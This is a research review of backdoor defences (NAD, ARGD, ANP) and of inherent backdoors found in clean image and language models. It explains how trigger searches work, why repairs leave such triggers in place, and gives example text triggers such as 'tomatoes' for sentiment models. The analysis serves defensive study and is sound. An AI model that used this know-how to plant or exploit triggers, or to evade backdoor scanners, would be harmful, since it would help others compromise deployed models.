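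To explain how the student loses its own backdoor, Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has already weakened the trigger's effect in the teacher and strengthened the benign neurons, and that the student's own training adds to this. They also argue that backdoor neurons receive a training signal through the attention map even when clean images don't activate them. This cannot be true of a neuron whose output F is exactly zero, because the derivative of F² is 2F, which is also zero, so the squared-sum map gives the neuron no direct gradient. The map can still affect neurons that respond weakly to clean images, and changes in earlier layers may alter the inputs of neurons that output zero.

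Summing over channels seems to matter. When Li and colleagues matched raw activations channel by channel, the ASR of BadNets stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% when they matched attention maps. Matching raw activations also did far worse than fine-tuning without a teacher. One possible reason is that the student and teacher start with similar activations on clean images, so matching every channel keeps the student close to its original weights.

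NAD seems to disrupt the model first and then rebuild it. After one epoch with the squared sum, accuracy had dropped from 85.86% to 47.25% and the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 1.36%. By the fifth epoch, accuracy had recovered to 81.55%, while ASR was only 4.21%. The model can relearn the ordinary task from clean images, but these contain no examples of the trigger rule.

Li and colleagues repeated NAD five times against BadNets, but ASR fell no further and in some cases rose by about two points. They also found that a student trained for 20 epochs could overfit to its partly repaired teacher. To prevent this, they stop training once accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, at around the fifth epoch.

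### Which teacher works?

Li and colleagues next varied the teacher and the student. ASR fell only slightly when the original backdoored model was the teacher and a fine-tuned model was the student, but it fell drastically when both were fine-tuned. So the teacher must differ from the backdoored model in some useful way, and more training on clean data isn't enough.

A teacher trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data also worked. It cut average ASR by more than 80% and beat the fine-tuned teacher on the Trojan attack, but the student lost much more accuracy. With 20% of the clean data, the scratch-trained teacher gave an ASR 0.15 points lower than the fine-tuned teacher did, and an accuracy 2.5 points lower. Li and colleagues therefore preferred fine-tuning. *BeDKD* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a language-model defence whose teacher is a separate model fine-tuned on a large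 clean dataset, and objects that many defenders don't have that much clean data.

Attention maps have no channel dimension, so the teacher and student can have different depths and widths. Li and colleagues tried five teacher architectures against BadNets, all trained from scratch and only 61% to 65% accurate. A poor classifier can evidently still help to remove a backdoor as a teacher, since the students' ASR fell to between 2.95% and 4.68%. The students' accuracy was between 74.53% and 79.07%.

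### ARGD adds the relations between layers

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, criticise NAD for comparing each student map only with the teacher's map at the same layer. This ignores how attention changes from one layer to the next. Their method, ARGD, treats the maps as the nodes of a graph and gives every pair of nodes an edge, whose value is the distance between the two maps after resizing. It then minimises cross-entropy plus three further losses:

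- The node loss is the average distance between normalised student and teacher maps at the same layer, essentially NAD's attention loss.
- The edge loss is the average squared difference between the student's edge values and the teacher's.
- The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map and weights each comparison by how closely the two are related, using weights learned during the repair.

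Xia and colleagues repeated the six attacks on WRN-16-1, this time using CIFAR-10 for all of them and again with 5% clean data. The first row gives the average for the backdoored models, in percent.

| Repair | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.53 | 81.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.29 | 79.31 |
| NAD (node loss only) | 5.70 | 79.04 |
| Node and edge losses | 3.03 | 79.88 |
| ARGD (all three losses) | 2.41 | 80.38 |

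Most of ARGD's improvement over NAD comes from the edge loss. ARGD's advantage was largest with 1% clean data, where it had 76.57% accuracy and NAD had 64.06%.

NAD's lead over fine-tuning also shrank in these results, from 30 points in the original study to 0.6 points, and on SIG it did worse than fine-tuning (11.78% against 9.12%). This may be partly because Xia and colleagues gave the fine-tuning baseline ten extra epochs and poisoned 20% of the data in five of the six attacks, whereas Li and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10%. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that fine-tuning generally works well when the attacker has poisoned at least 10% of the data and fails at 5% or below. Heavy poisoning therefore makes a backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning, which leaves NAD little room to improve on its fine-tuned teacher.

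### Assumptions about the teacher, the data and the trigger

NAD relies on fine-tuning to remove some of the backdoor from the teacher. Otherwise the two models' attention maps hardly differ, and the attention loss barely changes the student. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered average ASR over four attacks only from 89.94% to 74.36%, and the ASR of BadNets stayed above 99%. Their plots of the model's features for the Blend attack may explain why fine-tuning removed so little. Images with the trigger form a separate cluster at 10% poisoning, but at 1% they are mixed with clean images of the target class. A teacher fine-tuned from such a model would keep most of its backdoor.

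NAD also assumes that training on clean data won't preserve the backdoor. Both parts of its loss use only clean images, so, as in plain fine-tuning, the loss neither preserves nor changes a weight that matters only when the trigger is present. NAD relies on the rest of the retraining to disturb such a weight. If the weight also helps classify clean images, cross-entropy tends to preserve that contribution.

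For NAD to work, the trigger must also produce responses that differ from useful ones. In the backdoored models that Li and colleagues visualised, the attention maps of triggered images concentrated on the trigger in all three blocks. To make the difference less obvious, they trained a model with the BadNets checkerboard in the centre of the image, where the object usually is. With the trigger at full contrast, fine-tuning left an ASR of 90.77%, but NAD with a larger β reduced it to 5.83%. NAD can therefore remove a backdoor whose trigger is in the same place as the object. However, the checkerboard doesn't appear in the clean images, so the test doesn't cover triggers built from features that the model uses to recognise the object.

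## Where inherent backdoors come from

Nobody plants an inherent backdoor, so it must come from the training data, the architecture, the training procedure or some combination of them. Tao and colleagues searched 54 downloaded models for triggers and then varied these factors in turn. They conclude that the composition of the dataset is the main cause, and their experiments give this claim fair support. They suspect that models pick up low-level features that accompany a class in the training images, and that triggers exploit these features, but this explanation is still a conjecture.

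### How the search works

The search minimises the two-part loss given earlier, which combines an exploitation loss for missing the target label with a regulation loss for changing the image too much. Adjusting the trigger requires calculating the gradient of this loss through the model's weights, so an attacker needs a copy of the model.

For a patch, the search adjusts the mask and the pattern directly. Dynamic and input-aware triggers differ from image to image, so the search trains small networks that compute the mask and pattern from each image. This takes more data, with 2,000 images per ImageNet model and 5,000 per CIFAR-10 model. For colour filters and styles, a ready-made encoder turns the image into features, a single convolutional layer alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The search adjusts only the convolutional layer's weights.

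In the 2022 version, Tao and colleagues first tried the search on models with injected backdoors. Most of the triggers it found looked like the planted ones. Those it found for the composite and invisible attacks looked different, yet some still had an attack success rate of 100%. A successful search therefore shows that a trigger of a given kind works on the model, but other triggers of that kind may work as well. In clean models too, a trigger's appearance may depend partly on where the search ended.

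### 315 triggers in 54 models

Tao and colleagues found 315 inherent backdoors in 54 models from public websites, an average of just under six per model, with at least one in every model. The set included 20 ImageNet models, 20 CIFAR-10 models and 14 language models.

The 2022 version reports the same 315 backdoors in 56 models. The other two models analyse compiled programs. One judges whether two pieces of binary code are similar, and the other predicts the names of functions. Adding five instructions achieved an ASR above 80% in both. The 2024 version leaves these two models out but keeps the total, even though the 2022 version says that each of the 56 had at least one backdoor. Perhaps the 315 never included backdoors in those two models. In any case, the total depends on how many trigger types and target labels one tries, so it mainly shows that working triggers are common.

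Tao and colleagues also ran three existing scanners, which look for triggers to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which optimises a mask and a pattern while keeping the mask small, found 24 inherent backdoors. ABS, which amplifies individual neurons to find suspicious ones and then builds a trigger from them, found 53. Pixel, which uses a smooth approximation of the number of changed pixels, found 65. All of these were patches, whereas the 315 found by the new search cover all four classes, so the comparison doesn't show that the new search is better at finding patches.

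A scanner that finds a trigger in a clean model has produced a false alarm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, describes such false alarms as a primary concern about what it calls natural vulnerabilities.

The next table gives the results for the 20 CIFAR-10 models, in percent. The range runs from the least to the most vulnerable model.

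| Trigger | Average ASR, universal | Range, universal | Average ASR, label-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31 | 75.89–95.54 | 94.52 |
| Dynamic | 83.58 | 59.10–97.96 | 89.22 |
| Input-aware | 57.73 | 37.46–82.08 | 46.99 |
| Composite | 99.95 | 99.86–100 | 99.96 |
| WaNet | 31.50 | 18.90–46.38 | 44.50 |
| Invisible | 95.53 | 73.45–99.60 | 91.22 |
| Blend | 86.39 | 61.34–99.91 | 94.67 |
| Reflection | 79.72 | 60.47–91.89 | 83.92 |
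| SIG | 68.65 | 39.32–86.31 | 73.45 |
| Filter | 67.99 | 29.51–94.41 | 68.31 |
| DFST | 89.78 | 74.12–98.08 | 96.64 |

Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target labels on each model and recorded the highest ASR, so the universal figures are averages of these maxima across models. The label-specific figures, from three to five pairs of classes per model, were probably calculated the same way. That would explain why the label-specific average for patches is higher than the universal one, even though the 2022 version describes label-specific patches as generally weaker. An attacker who can choose any target gets roughly the rates in the table, but one who needs a particular target may do much worse.

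The language models had triggers of at most ten words with an ASR above 80%. The origin of these triggers is sometimes easy to guess, which is rarely true of image triggers. Putting "compelling refreshing refreshing" in front of a negative film review made a clean model classify it as positive. These words presumably appear mostly in favourable reviews, so the model has learned a real association but gives it too much weight. The single word "tomatoes" caused about 90% of test reviews to be misclassified, perhaps because it often follows "rotten".

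### Why warping mostly fails

WaNet, which warps the image slightly, is the one trigger type for which the search largely failed. Its average success rate of 31.50% overstates the trigger's effect because it includes images that already belong to the target class. If the model still classifies those images correctly, the trigger shifted only about 24% of the others to the target class.

Tao and colleagues conclude that inherent backdoors of the WaNet type don't exist in the wild. They argue that WaNet twists lines in a very specific way that doesn't occur in the real world, so a model trained on clean images wouldn't learn to associate it with a class. If they are right, this supports the idea that triggers come from the data, since a trigger would work only if the training images contained something like it.

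Another of their results makes this less convincing. They also searched for a trigger outside the four classes, a fixed change to the image's frequency spectrum, which describes how much coarse and fine pattern a picture contains. On average, it caused the 20 CIFAR-10 models to classify 89.40% of images as "automobile". The change looks like raindrops or ripples on water, which occur in the real world but have no obvious connection with cars. Evidently, people can't reliably predict whether a pattern will work as a trigger by whether they recognise it from real life.

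The search may also have missed some warping triggers. In the 2022 version, it uses a convolutional layer in place of the warping. Such a layer treats all parts of an image alike, while WaNet moves pixels by different amounts in different places. However, Tao and colleagues don't list WaNet among the injected triggers that the search failed to reproduce visually. A planted warp is presumably easier to find, because the model has been trained to respond to it. With a single victim class, the ASR reached 60.76% on one model. It is safer to say that the search found no reliable warping triggers than that none exist.

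### Half an image as a trigger

A composite trigger found in a clean model can work simply because it contains features of the target class. In the injected attack, the attacker trains the model to output a third class when two particular objects appear together. An airplane in a picture of a car might produce "cat", for example, which is clearly wrong. In a clean model, the search can fill half the picture with anything, including features of the target class. One of the inherent composite triggers that Tao and colleagues show resembles part of an airplane. If its target class was also "airplane", the model was correctly recognizing half an airplane.

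A person shown an image that is half dog and half airplane has no particular reason to label it "dog" rather than "airplane". Such triggers meet the perception condition only because it uses a size limit instead of a person's judgement, and the injected attack also covers 50% of the image. Without a test on people, the 99.95% figure is little evidence of any weakness in the models.

Excluding composite triggers would lower the total of 315, but inherent backdoors would still be common, since even the least vulnerable CIFAR-10 model had a patch with an ASR of 75.89%. Composite triggers also don't fit the proposed explanation very well because, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, they may not rely on low-level features.

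### Do triggers work on other architectures?

If inherent backdoors come from the data, a trigger found on one model should also work on others trained on the same data. Tao and colleagues tested this on eight CIFAR-10 models from one public collection. They searched for triggers that worked on VGG13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet at once, then tried them on the other five models. The four triggers were universal and label-specific versions of a patch and a feature-space change. The universal versions had "cat" as the target, and the label-specific versions made models classify dogs as cats.

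Most of the triggers had an ASR above 70% on models not used in the search. The universal feature-space trigger did worse on ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v3, where its ASR was about 50%. Tao and colleagues compare this with the 10% expected from random guessing. That is a low baseline, particularly for dogs and cats, which look alike. A patch that merely disrupts the picture might make a model classify many dogs as cats, so a random patch of the same size would have been a better control.

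Searching on three models at once also favours triggers that transfer, because a trigger that exploits a quirk of one network can't work on all three. The experiment shows that some inherent triggers transfer, but not that they usually do.

The next experiment suggests that many don't. This time, Tao and colleagues searched for triggers on two models from the same architecture family, then tested them on models inside and outside that family. Triggers from two VGG networks had high ASRs on all VGG models but much lower ones on other architectures, except for the patch that makes models classify dogs as cats. DenseNet triggers behaved similarly. The two ResNet patches also worked on some larger networks from other families but did poorly on the two VGG models with the fewest layers.

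Tao and colleagues infer that triggers built on a diverse set of architectures would work on all models, and that the problem therefore lies more in the dataset. This inference is weak because a search over many architectures picks out whatever they have in common, and so provides no evidence about triggers that work on only one family. The data are a plausible source of the patch that worked on every model, but architecture clearly matters too for the other triggers.

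### Three models, three samples of the data

The most direct test of the dataset's role used three models, each trained on a random 80% of the training data. Using the same victim and target classes each time, Tao and colleagues searched for a patch on each model and tested it on all three. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Trigger found on | ASR on that model | ASR on the two others |
|---|---|---|
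| Model 0 | 95.20 | 93.20 on Model 1, 96.30 on Model 2 |
| Model 1 | 91.80 | 85.90 on Model 0, 91.50 on Model 2 |
| Model 2 | 93.10 | 81.60 on Model 0, 80.90 on Model 1 |

Each search used a single model, so nothing in it favoured triggers that transfer to other models. Even so, the three triggers had an average ASR of 88.2% on the other two models, with a range of 80.90% to 96.30%, compared with 93.4% on their own models. The trigger from Model 0 did slightly better on Model 2 than on Model 0. All three triggers also consisted mostly of blue pixels, which is hard to attribute to chance because the searches were separate.

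This is the best evidence that the triggers reflect something all three models learned, but it is weaker evidence about where they learned it, because the models trained on largely the same images. Two random 80% samples of a dataset share about four fifths of their images. Models trained on separate halves of the data would have been a stricter test.

The blue colour of the patches is also unexplained. Chen and colleagues argue that a trigger search on clean code models finds associations already in the data, and the blue patches are the closest equivalent for images. But Tao and colleagues don't show that blue is more common in training images of the target class. If the classes were dogs and cats again, as in the architecture test, blue isn't an obvious mark of a cat. It might come from backgrounds or suppress evidence for "dog". Recolouring the training images and repeating the search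 would help settle this.

### ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer

All the models so far are convolutional networks. A Vision Transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into squares and can relate every square to every other from the first layer on. Tao and colleagues trained a ViT on CIFAR-10, searched for triggers on it and on ResNet-50, and tested each model's triggers on the other.

The ResNet-50 triggers rarely worked on the ViT, but some of the ViT triggers worked on ResNet-50. The one that makes a model classify dogs as cats had an ASR of 80.40% on the ViT and 72.40% on ResNet-50. Tao and colleagues observed that the ViT triggers showed features of the target class, while the one from ResNet-50 consisted of random-looking pixels.

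They take this to mean that architecture has a limited effect when a trigger shows features of the target class. But the result fits poorly with the low-level explanation. Both models learned from the same dataset, yet the trigger that transfers between them is the one with recognisable content. The trigger made of random-looking pixels, which seems a better match for "low-level spurious features", does not transfer from ResNet-50. The dataset may contain a faint pattern that only convolutional networks pick up, or the pixels may exploit the way such networks process images and have little to do with the data. Results from one ViT and one convolutional network aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

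### Changing the training settings

For the last factor, Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, changing one setting at a time. The default was a batch size of 256, 100 epochs, a learning rate of 0.01 and plain stochastic gradient descent. They tried two alternatives for each of six settings, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original model's. They then applied the triggers from the first architecture experiment.

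Smaller batches lowered the ASR of all four triggers by around 20%, but it remained around 50% or more. There was no visible difference between batches of 64 and 128. The number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made little difference. Switching to the Adam optimiser mainly affected the universal patch, and changing the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training mainly affected the universal feature-space trigger.

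Tao and colleagues suggest that such changes lead the model to rely on other low-level features, but they didn't measure this. The settings that made little difference serve as a rough control. Those models were also trained from scratch, so retraining alone probably doesn't explain the drop with smaller batches.

All of these tests use only the original trigger, so a search on the retrained model might still find another trigger that works just as well. The results therefore support the claim that ordinary changes in training don't remove these triggers, but they can't show that any training setting makes a model safer.

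### Non-robust features, the older theory

The idea that models rely on real but fragile patterns in the data predates the work on inherent backdoors. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used it to explain adversarial examples. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

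E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

E stands for the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because both lower the loss.

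A small example shows how such a feature could become a trigger. Suppose a model adds up evidence from shape and texture, where a positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "cat". In a photograph of a dog, shape contributes +2 and texture +0.5. In ordinary images, texture contributes between −1 and +1, so it rarely changes the classification when the shape is clear. A patch that lowers the texture contribution to −3 brings the total to −1, and the model classifies the image as a cat although the dog's shape is intact. Training never corrects this, because no training image has such an extreme texture.

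To show that non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made a standard model predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, nearly every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. Yet when the new classes were random, a new model trained on this dataset classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images from the same original class received the same wrong label, so their visible content was consistently paired with the wrong class. The model still reached 43.7%. The perturbations must have carried information about the new classes that also holds for untouched images.

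The theory also predicts that adversarial examples transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the harder dataset, which they had built with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained model of that architecture. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that triggers transfer best between similar networks. So data and architecture both matter, because the data contain the features and the architecture influences which of them a model learns.

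There is a gap between this theory and inherent backdoors, however. In the second formula, the adversary can choose a different change for every image, whereas a trigger has to be one rule g for all of them. The quantity that matters for a trigger is

min over g of E[y · f(g(x))]

with the minimum outside the average. If Δ permits the same changes, this can never be lower than the version with the minimum inside. A feature that a trigger can reverse is therefore also non-robust, but a non-robust feature need not have a trigger. Ilyas and colleagues explain why models are fragile, and something more is needed to explain why a single patch works on most images.

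A feature is robust only with respect to a particular Δ, so the size of the change also matters. A feature that withstands faint noise may fail under a bright patch. Tao and colleagues' results for adversarially trained models support this. Adversarial training trains the model on perturbed images with their correct labels, which discourages it from using features that small perturbations can reverse. This should remove inherent patches that rely only on such features, but patches still had an ASR above 70% on ImageNet models trained against small perturbations. Only the strongest training pushed the necessary patch over the size limit, and that model's clean accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. The ASR of feature-space triggers fell to 20% at a perturbation budget of 1.0 but was 60% at a budget of 3.0. Many inherent triggers evidently use features that are robust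 in the sense of the 2019 experiments.

### Real signal, sampling accident or quirk

Later papers disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. The ViT trigger, which contains visible features of the target class, would fit that description. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are real features, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

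Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) try to separate them in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They distinguish perturbations that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one set of weights. They attack one model and test the perturbed inputs on four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the perturbation also changes those four models' predictions, they attribute it to the data. On CIFAR-10, the weakest attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly used data features.

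Bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95.1% of the time, but those designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time. An inherent trigger has to work on thousands of different images and changes them substantially, so it is more likely to be a data feature than a bug. The transfer between the three models trained on 80% of the data also suggests this.

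This measure doesn't test whether a trigger transfers across architectures, because the four comparison models share the architecture of the model under attack. A trigger found on one ResNet-50 could work on four others, count as a data feature, and still fail on a ViT. "Data feature" here means a feature that a given architecture reliably learns from a given dataset.

Even if inherent triggers come from the data, the association behind them could be genuine or accidental. Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features help classify new images and so are not an artefact of a limited sample. The TrojAI report instead hypothesizes that sampling bias leads clean models to learn erroneous correlations. Tao and colleagues write that models "learn or overfit on" low-level spurious features, which covers both possibilities.

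Tao and colleagues suggest that a more diverse dataset may mitigate inherent backdoors. That should help if blue pixels accompany the target class only because of which images happened to be collected. If the association also holds outside the dataset, more data will contain it too, and a model trained only for accuracy will keep using it. Testing whether the feature behind a trigger predicts the class in newly collected images would help distinguish the two cases, but it requires identifying the feature first.

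## Why these repairs leave inherent backdoors in place

ANP and NAD work on injected backdoors because an injected trigger usually relies on features that the model doesn't need for its ordinary task. ANP tries to remove these features by pruning unusually sensitive neurons, and NAD relies on fine-tuning to weaken them in the teacher. An inherent trigger probably works through features that the model uses to classify ordinary images, so neither method is likely to remove them.

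Tao and colleagues' two-sentence explanation is that the repairs aim to eliminate abnormal behaviour caused by injected backdoors without affecting normal functions, whereas inherent backdoors come from low-level features that models learn from normal training data. They did not record which neurons an inherent trigger activates, or what ANP and NAD do to those neurons. Any step-by-step account of the failure is therefore an inference from how the two methods work.

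### ANP on a clean model

A clean model can also have neurons that are sensitive to rescaling, and ANP may prune some of them. But a planted behaviour didn't cause their sensitivity, so there is no reason to expect an inherent trigger to depend on them.

Poisoned models also seem to contain sensitive neurons that are unrelated to the backdoor. Wu and Wang stopped ANP after 20, 100, 400 or 2,000 optimisation steps on a BadNets model. After 2,000 steps, they had to prune about one percentage point more of the neurons before the ASR fell. They conjecture that ANP gives low masks to some of these unrelated neurons late in the optimisation. In a clean model, every neuron with a low mask would be unrelated to an injected backdoor.

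Both parts of ANP's objective also protect neurons that correct answers depend on. Turning down such a neuron raises the loss on clean images, and usually the loss under the worst perturbation too, because that loss is computed on the same images and labels. If an inherent trigger works through such neurons, ANP will tend to keep them.

### A model with three neurons

A small invented model shows the difference in numbers. It distinguishes two classes, A and T, using three neurons. Neuron u responds to a feature of class A, v to a feature of class T, and d to a planted trigger. The model computes two scores, or logits, and chooses the class with the higher one:

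score of A = 2u

score of T = 2v + 10d

The planted trigger raises d to 1. The inherent trigger is a pattern that raises v to 3, although no ordinary image raises v above about 1. The score of A is the same in all three versions of the model.

| Image | u, v, d | Score of A | Score of T | T without d | T without d and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Clean T | 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
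| A with planted trigger | 1, 0.1, 1 | 2 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A with inherent trigger | 1, 3, 0.1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

If the neurons have no bias, rescaling a neuron by up to 40% multiplies its output by between 0.6 and 1.4. For the clean A image, the worst-case rescaling lowers u to 0.6 and raises v and d to 0.14. The scores become 1.2 for A and 1.68 for T, so the model classifies the image as T even though it has no trigger. The output of d rises by only 0.04, but its weight of 10 means this adds 0.4 to T's score. Without d, the same rescaling gives 1.2 for A and 0.28 for T, and the model still classifies the image as A.

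The sensitivity therefore points to d. Pruning it disables the planted trigger, and the model still classifies both clean images correctly.

The inherent trigger still works after this pruning, by a score of 6 to 2. Pruning v as well would stop it, but the model would then classify the clean T image as A, by 0.2 to 0. Any mask setting that removes v completely causes this error, because v is the only remaining evidence for class T.

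ANP would make the same choice, pruning d from the poisoned model and leaving v in a clean version that has u and v but no d. With equal numbers of the two clean images, cross-entropy loss, and Wu and Wang's settings of 0.2 for α and 0.4 for ε, pruning d lowers ANP's objective from 0.43 to 0.28 in the poisoned model. Pruning v raises it from 0.26 to 0.50 in the clean one.

Real networks usually represent a feature with many neurons, which leaves each one less protected from pruning. Suppose 100 neurons split v's contribution equally. Pruning one of them reduces the T score of the clean T image only from 2 to 1.98, but it also reduces the score from the inherent trigger only from 6 to 5.94.

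Pruning 70 of the 100 would stop the trigger, because the triggered image would then score 1.8 for T and 2 for A. The clean T image would still be classified correctly, by 0.6 to 0.2. A less typical T image, with v at 0.3 instead of 1, would be misclassified, because its T score would fall from 0.6 to 0.18. So pruning may be able to weaken an inherent trigger somewhat, though unusual images would be misclassified first. But nothing in ANP's procedure leads it to do this pruning, because no clean image raises v to 3 and ANP's rescaling raises it only to 1.4.

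In this example, the model could block the harmful response without losing the useful feature. If it capped v at 0.9, the inherent trigger would give T a score of 1.8, just below A's 2, and the clean T image would still be classified as T, by 1.8 to 0.2. ANP can't make this change, because it can only keep a neuron's weights or set them to zero. NAD can change weights freely and might in principle learn something like a cap, but only if doing so reduced the loss on its training images.

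### NAD with a clean teacher

NAD changes the student by reducing its differences from the teacher, a copy of the suspect model fine-tuned on clean images. When the suspect model is clean, the teacher has no planted rule for fine-tuning to weaken. Fine-tuning also tends to preserve the feature behind an inherent trigger, because that feature appears with its class in the defender's clean images, much as it did in the original training data. The teacher then has the same feature as the student.

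Matching the teacher's attention maps can even protect that feature. Suppose each neuron in the clean model, which has only u and v, responds separately to the left and right halves of an image. When a T object is on the left, u outputs 0.1 on both sides, while v outputs 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The squared-sum map is then 1.01 on the left and 0.01 on the right. A student identical to its teacher has an attention loss of zero. If the student loses v, its map becomes 0.01 on both sides, and after normalisation the attention loss is about 0.76. NAD multiplies this loss by β and adds it to the cross-entropy loss, which also rises because the student can no longer recognise class T.

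Neither loss depends on the effect v has when its value is 3, because no clean image produces that value. The student could learn to ignore such an extreme response without increasing either loss, but nothing in the training encourages it to.

NAD disrupts the student's features. Its high learning rate cut accuracy to about half in the first epoch of the BadNets test, and retraining on that scale could easily disable a particular inherent trigger. But the student then relearns the task from clean images in which the same low-level features accompany the same classes. It may respond to those features slightly differently than before, and a new trigger search could exploit that response. It is therefore safer to predict that some inherent trigger will work after NAD than that the original one will. A teacher trained from scratch on the clean images would have the same weakness, since it would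 learn from the same data.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li et al.) suggests another reason why retraining removes some planted triggers. Random cropping adds black edges to the training images, and these may resemble the black-and-white square that BadNets uses. The model would then train on something like the trigger with the correct label, and unlearn the association. For a trigger made of another class's colour or texture, the model would need to train on images such as a dog with an extreme amount of "cat" texture, labelled "dog". Cropping, flipping and blanking out squares don't produce such images.

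Li and colleagues also think that retraining on correctly labeled images with a trigger repairs a model more easily when only a few neurons cause the backdoor. This is how they explained why such retraining worked against BadNets but failed against the clean-label attack. If they are right, a trigger that works through a feature shared by many neurons should be among the harder ones to remove, even when the model is retrained on such images.

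Repairs may also fail because of redundancy, since a class usually has several features. A repair might remove the feature that an inherent trigger used, but a new search would then find a trigger based on another. The result of a new-trigger test would be the same if the repair had done nothing. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to run both tests and record which neurons each trigger activates.

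### Do inherent triggers use the class's own neurons?

Tao and colleagues tested two methods for detecting triggered inputs, and the results bear indirectly on this question. The first, STRIP, blends an input with many clean images and measures how much the model's predictions vary. A planted trigger tends to force the target label whichever image is blended in, so unusually stable predictions suggest that a trigger is present. They tested STRIP on 20 clean ImageNet models, with its threshold set to reject 1% of clean images. With universal inherent patches, STRIP let through fewer than 20% of the triggered images on only four models. It stayed below 20% on one model with label-specific patches and on none with feature-space triggers.

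Tao and colleagues explain that inherent triggers exploit features the model has learned normally, and that these features mix with those of the added images. This is plausible, but STRIP measures only the model's predictions. Its failure to detect inherent triggers shows that they don't dominate a blended image as planted triggers do, but a trigger could be this weak without using the features of any class.

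The second method, Activation Clustering, uses activations from the last hidden layer to divide the images for each label into two clusters. It then measures how well the clusters separate, since triggered images should form their own group. Sets with inherent triggers had scores similar to entirely clean sets, as we would expect if the triggers activated ordinary features. But many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers, so the measure was already unreliable on these models.

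The best evidence comes from *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one behind Fine-pruning), which addresses a different problem. Scanners often report a backdoor in a clean model because they have found an inherent trigger. *EX-RAY*, which calls inherent backdoors "natural", tried to filter out these false alarms by checking which neurons a trigger affects. In one of its examples, a 25-by-25-pixel patch makes a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch shows what look like a junco's eyes and beak.

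EX-RAY takes two sets of images and finds the smallest group of neurons in a late layer that accounts for the difference between them. For a victim class V and a target class T, it looks for a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, such that

h(g(x_V) · (1 − M) + g(x_T) · M) = T

h(g(x_T) · (1 − M) + g(x_V) · M) = V

Here g computes the activations at the chosen layer and h is the rest of the network. Swapping the masked activations between an image of V and an image of T must also swap their labels. Liu and colleagues require both directions because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the victim class as well as by adding features of the target class.

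EX-RAY computes one mask comparing clean V images with clean T images, and another comparing clean V images with V images carrying the trigger. If the masks overlap enough, or if each works in place of the other, it classifies the trigger as natural. If all the triggers found in a model are natural, it classifies the model as clean.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the models that ABS, the scanner that amplifies individual neurons, had flagged in several rounds of the TrojAI competition and in a smaller ImageNet test. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts of flagged models before and after EX-RAY.

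| Models and trigger type | Clean models flagged by ABS | Share cleared by EX-RAY | Poisoned models flagged by ABS | Share wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon | 218 | 91% | 254 | 22% |
| TrojAI round 2, filter | 293 | 89% | 260 | 22% |
| TrojAI round 3, polygon | 208 | 78% | 235 | 15% |
| TrojAI round 3, filter | 334 | 88% | 213 | 30% |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon | 355 | 85% | 137 | 23% |
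| TrojAI round 4, filter | 376 | 88% | 331 | 27% |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 | 100% | 7 | 0% |

In most of the flagged clean models, the triggers affected roughly the neurons that separate the two classes, while in most of the poisoned models at least one trigger did not. This supports the central step in the argument about ANP, because pruning the neurons that separate two classes should make the model confuse them.

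This evidence is limited because the TrojAI images are artificial traffic signs on photographs of roads, and some classes differ only in a small symbol at the centre of the sign. A trigger that makes the model mistake one of these classes for another will almost inevitably resemble the symbol. The masks also cover only one late layer, whereas ANP prunes neurons throughout the network.

In a clean model whose classes included two almost identical signs, ABS found a small, arbitrary-looking pattern that made the model classify one sign as the other. The pattern did not resemble anything that distinguishes the signs, and EX-RAY wrongly classified it as injected. An inherent trigger therefore does not have to use the features of its target class. If one worked through sensitive neurons that are of little use for clean images, ANP might well remove it.

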